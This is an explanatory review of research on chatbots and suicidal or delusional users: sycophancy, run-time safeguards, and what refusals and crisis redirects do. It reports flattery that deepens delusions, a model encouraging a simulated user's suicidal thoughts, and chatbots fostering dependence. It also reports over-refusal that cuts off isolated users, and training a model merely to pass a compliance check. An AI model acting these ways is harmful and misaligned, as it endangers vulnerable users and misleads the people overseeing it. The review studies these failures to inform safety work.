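*Lost in Delusion* (2026) separated the habit of accepting a user's premises from other kinds of flattery. Long runs of acceptance were associated with much weaker safety responses to delusional users and slightly stronger ones to users who were distressed but not delusional. A person who says life has become unbearable may need a chatbot to take that seriously, while a person who says aircraft are stealing his thoughts needs it to disagree. Training that simply rewards disagreement could therefore help delusional users and hurt distressed ones.

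### When a filter is enough

A developer that wants only a record of compliance can buy a classifier, log its alerts and leave the model unchanged. It could also train the model just enough to pass a check. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that 18.78 percent of replies passed its test while scoring high on sycophancy. If a court accepted the pass rate as proof of reasonable care, the developer would have no reason to reduce the sycophancy.

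Warnings seem weaker still. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modeled a user who updates his beliefs correctly on the evidence he sees, and found that a flattering chatbot could still lead him into confident false beliefs. Telling him about the flattery made this less common but did not prevent it. Restricting the chatbot to true statements did not prevent it either. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a study of people, but it gives little reason to expect much from a disclaimer.

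In two studies, measures applied while a model was running improved its replies without filtering them or retraining the model. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gave a model a running score of how delusional a simulated conversation had become, which shifted its replies from elaborating on the delusion toward caution and neutral clarification. Lu and colleagues limited how far a model's activations could drift from its default character. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in tests designed to provoke them, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, math, following instructions and emotional intelligence. They also replayed a conversation in which Llama 3.3 had ended by encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With the limit in place, the model treated those thoughts as signs of serious distress.

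Lu and colleagues' limit works inside the model, but a developer can switch it off like a guardrail, leaving the trained model as it was. Such measures could suit a developer that cannot afford retraining or needs protection before its next model is ready. The researchers did not test the limit on any leading commercial model, and the conversations they replayed were individual examples.

Retraining alone also leaves some dangers unaddressed. If a user starts a new chat every night, even a well-trained model cannot respond to warning signs from the night before unless software passes them on, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. OpenAI reported that in tests where the danger was spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant. It had both added the summaries and trained the model to use them, so the figure does not separate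 the effects of the two changes.

The experiments therefore only partly support the claim that preventing harm in month-long conversations requires retraining. They show that training determines much of how a model behaves as a conversation grows, and that a filter judging one message at a time is poorly suited to gradual harm. But none of them compared retraining with a good system of run-time measures on the same distressed users over months, so they do not show that retraining works better.

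A plaintiff could still use these methods to show that a safer model was feasible. Moore and colleagues left the transcript unchanged when they generated new replies, which avoids the difficulty of replaying a transcript through a retrained model. A jury could see how a newer model would have answered each message the user sent, but not how the user would have responded.

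## What refusals and crisis-line messages do to users

Replaying a transcript with a better model shows what that model would write, but not how the user would respond. The harm from over-refusal depends on that response. If people who receive only a hotline number usually call it, or close the app and talk to a friend, a defensive chatbot does little damage. If they do neither, it may leave them alone at a dangerous moment. Researchers have asked users how they feel about chatbots and refusals, and have run a few trials of crisis messages, but the trials used short scripted texts, not modern chatbots.

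### What users say about the help they get

McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025). They found that 13.1 percent, representing about 5.4 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22.2 percent among those aged 18 to 21, though only 147 people in that group answered. About two-thirds of the users sought such advice at least monthly, and 92.7 percent found it somewhat or very helpful.

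Miers and Yeh rely on such surveys when they argue that developers should keep their chatbots in these conversations. But the question covers a bad day at school as well as despair, and the survey didn't ask what the chatbot had advised or whether the user had a diagnosed illness. A flattering reply can also feel helpful. Users liked the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, so a high approval rating doesn't show that the advice was good.

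*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide, and one wrote that it had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for this at least once.

These 30 reports matter, but they cannot establish how many deaths the app prevented or caused. The study included only people who had used Replika for more than a month, which left out anyone who quit sooner, and it could not include students who had died. It had no comparison group of students who didn't use the app, and the researchers themselves warn of selection bias. More than a third of the students reported no positive outcome.

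The app's design also makes it harder to use this study as an argument against crisis redirects. At the time, Replika immediately referred users who typed certain words about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse to human help, including the US crisis hotline. The 30 students credited an app that gave out crisis numbers and that they kept using. Their reports support redirecting users within a continuing relationship more than they support never redirecting them.

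### What people did after a crisis conversation

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults to describe one time they turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About a third said they had no professional or friend available, a third feared people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone.

None of the 53 users reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. But 60 percent took another constructive step. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22 percent), sought professional care (20 percent) or talked to a friend or relative (18 percent).

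The absence of helpline callers among the 53 respondents is not decisive. If 5 percent of such people called a helpline, a random sample of 53 would contain no callers about one time in 15. This sample was not random, and some of the chatbots may never have suggested a helpline. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and 79 percent of the respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four said active suicidal thoughts prompted the conversation. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, a defendant in the coordinated proceeding. The study is still useful because it records what people did next, which most surveys of chatbot users leave out.

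### How people take a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted polite changes of subject as refusals, as well as flat rejections.

Some users felt shame or betrayal. One said that when the chatbot stopped talking, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he aged, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilizing and began to wonder how the company might use what he had told it. A third preferred flat refusals to gentle ones because she could at least recognize them.

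The user who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. A user with a disability, by contrast, avoided the 988 line because it had once checked her location and she feared a police visit. Suggestions such as taking a walk outside distressed her.

The professionals were more favorable to redirects. Several argued that a chatbot's replies are too unpredictable in a crisis and that it is safest to send the person to a human. But one said a bare crisis number could feel as if the chatbot were "hanging up" on the person, and another thought a hopeless user might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

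Participants in the survey rated sample refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. They expected the effects over weeks or months to be better than the immediate ones. Tang and colleagues took most of the refusals from online complaints, so the averages are more favorable to refusal than they first appear. But the groups were small, and participants were mostly rating refusals other people had received.

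*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a scripted ending to a conversation that felt like therapy can leave a distressed person isolated, and so raise the physical danger that the refusal was meant to prevent. It calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The mechanism is plausible, but the paper supports it with users' descriptions and does not measure how often it happens.

### Trials of crisis messages

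Search engines and social networks have shown hotline numbers to distressed users for years. But Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research had examined whether young people use the numbers that platforms show them automatically.

The best evidence comes from Koko, an app on which users help one another reframe stressful situations. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), studied 1,580 users whose posts a classifier, sometimes with human moderators, had marked as signs of a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use it, and only 21.8 percent answered "very likely". The rest could tap on their reasons for reluctance and read short answers. The most common reasons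 were "I just want to chat" (53.1 percent) and fear that someone would call the police (42.5 percent). The app told users with that fear that such interventions happen in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar idea on the website of the Dutch national helpline. Their 1,222 participants had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Half read a message that answered their particular doubt, with quotations from counselors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read general advice. Everyone then chose between a button for the helpline and a button to leave.

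| Trial and group | Measure | Plain referral or advice | With answers to doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koko, those who answered the follow-up | Said they had used a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Koko, everyone in the trial | Same, counting those who did not answer as non-users | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Dutch helpline, those who finished | Clicked the link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |

Only 41 percent of the Koko users answered the follow-up, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. The outcome was also self-reported, and one of the researchers had co-founded the company. The Dutch trial recorded clicks and found no benefit, although people who read the tailored message said they were somewhat more likely to make contact later. Nepal and colleagues report that, in earlier research, programs to encourage help-seeking likewise improved people's attitudes but not, on average,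 their behavior.

Some people evidently do act on a plain referral. Somewhere between 16 and 40 percent of Koko users with no extra help said they had used a service, and about a third of the reluctant Dutch visitors clicked. But most people in both trials did not. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* also reports low use of crisis services with a tool built to prompt people in real time, even though participants found it easy to use.

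People often don't follow through on referrals from human counselors either. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers to the US national line whom counselors had referred to health care. Of these callers, 41.9 percent followed through. The rate was 76.7 percent among those already in treatment and 26.1 percent among the others.

### The trial nobody has run

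No published trial appears to have randomly assigned distressed people to a chatbot that refuses, one that redirects, or one that stays and listens. In October 2026 Nepal and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested which forms of continued engagement best help people seek care. The Koko trial suggests that asking people what keeps them from getting help is useful, but chatbots rarely ask.

The trials bear on the hypothetical comparison in which a cautious model gives harmful replies to 2 percent of people in danger and an engaged model to 6 percent. The engaged model is still better for people in danger if more than about 4 percent of those who get only a hotline number from the cautious model would ignore it but accept help after a better reply. On Koko, answering people's doubts raised reported use of crisis services by 4.4 points across the whole trial and by 9.1 points among those who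 replied, but the Dutch trial found no gain in clicks. These results fall on both sides of the threshold, and neither trial measured suicide attempts or deaths.

A trial that assigned suicidal people to a flat refusal would be hard to justify ethically. A developer could more easily compare two acceptable replies, one that only gives a referral and one that also asks what might keep the user from seeking help. It could then ask users a day later whether they had contacted anyone. Koko did roughly this with ordinary product-testing software. A chatbot developer in litigation would have to expect the families' lawyers to request the results.

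### When staying in the conversation does harm

In their suits, the families describe the opposite danger, a chatbot that kept a person talking when it should have stopped. Surveys of satisfied users cannot rebut this claim because they leave out people in Adam Raine's position.

Evidence on dependence is suggestive but weak. In a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, published in 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. They chose how long to spend, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. In the Replika study, 90 percent of the students were lonely, compared with about 53 percent in earlier studies of American students, but Maples and colleagues could not say whether loneliness had drawn them to the app. In the main group, 23 percent said that Replika had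 stimulated their human relationships and 8 percent that it had displaced them.

Psychologists report both benefits and harms among patients who use chatbots. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 psychologists in April 2026. According to epocrates, 68 percent of those whose patients used chatbots said the patients felt supported or validated, 36 percent reported patients who had become dependent, and 15 percent reported distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with just one dependent patient counts toward the 36 percent. Only 6.3 percent of those invited took part.

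The audit by Nepal and colleagues suggests one way users could become dependent on chatbots. Chatbots that were quicker to stop encouraging users to seek outside help were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A chatbot can avoid over-refusal and still fail users by replacing the people it should direct them to.

### What clinicians recommend

The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) advises people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy and describes their handling of crises as limited and unpredictable. It recommends that developers "detect and interrupt harmful conversations", including those about self-harm, and involve psychologists in designing the safeguards. It also recommends reducing human-like features and limiting what a chatbot remembers, changes similar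 to those the plaintiffs' lawyers seek.

In the advisory, "interrupt" can mean changing the course of a conversation, which fits the rest of the document better than ending it, though a cautious lawyer could read the word as support for ending it. The advisory acknowledges that some young and vulnerable people may have no other private or safe outlet, especially if their homes are unsafe or they have no adult to trust.

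Safe-messaging guidance supports putting a hotline number in a chatbot's reply, but it was not designed to settle whether the chatbot should keep talking afterward. It generally advises people to leave out details of methods and include sources of help, and much of it is for people who write or post about suicide. For example, *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) drew on expert consensus to advise young people.

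Crisis training favors referring people to help within a continuing conversation. The program Question, Persuade, Refer teaches laypeople to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and then connect them to it. A message that gives only a crisis-line number skips the first two steps. Goel and colleagues reach a similar view from clinical principles suggesting that a referral should come with a sensitive response to what the person has said.

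In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), a clinician named Whiteside suggested that a chatbot talking to someone in acute danger offer to connect them to 988 and help them get through the next ten minutes. The response would be different for someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go. Whiteside also wanted the chatbot to admit that it is a machine and AI companies to help pay for the crisis services that would receive these calls.

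Clinicians do not all agree. The group whose letter the Raines cite wanted ChatGPT to answer any suicidal statement with little more than a referral, and several of the professionals in the interviews would have approved. They disagree partly about how far to trust the model, and the right amount of trust can change as models change.

### Where people go when a chatbot turns them away

There is almost no evidence on what happens to users whom chatbots turn away, and the three cases here are too few to show what most would do. One of the six users interviewed by Tang and colleagues switched to Gemini after ChatGPT's refusals, saying that Gemini could not go as deep but could at least offer some guidance. Another accepted the refusal but still felt that nobody could help. The user with a disability expected that losing ChatGPT would leave her "more alone and more sad" and would not fill her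 social calendar.

The largest natural experiment was Character.AI's exclusion of minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. No published study seems to have followed those teenagers to see whether they moved to other apps, talked more to friends or lost an outlet. They had plenty of alternatives. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28 percent used one daily. Some alternatives, particularly small companion apps, may be worse, but nobody has shown how many distressed users move to them.

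### Who loses most from a refusal

A refusal does the least harm when the person can get help elsewhere. Someone with a therapist, a nearby crisis center or a friend who will answer the phone may still act on a hotline message, even if it annoys them. The high follow-through among callers already in treatment supports this, as does the case of the man who lived ten minutes from the hospital.

Refusals do the most harm to people who cannot afford care, fear the police or cannot speak openly at home. These people also have the strongest reasons to choose a chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues' respondents cited a lack of other help and fear of judgment, so refusals probably do more harm on average to people who confide in chatbots than they would to the general population.

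It is harder to say whether refusals help or harm people who have grown attached to a chatbot. An abrupt ending may hurt them more than anyone else, but months of flattery can also harm them most. How the chatbot withdraws may matter a great deal for them. Interview participants wanted the chatbot to attribute a refusal to its own limits rather than to the user, ask a clarifying question first, or offer a choice between two services.

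How much a refusal harms a user also depends on what the model would have written instead. GPT-4o's replies grew riskier as conversations lengthened, so ending the conversation early might have been better for a user who was becoming delusional. If the same user were talking to a model that becomes safer with more history, ending early could cut off help that was starting to work. A fixed rule that ends such conversations therefore does users more harm as models improve.
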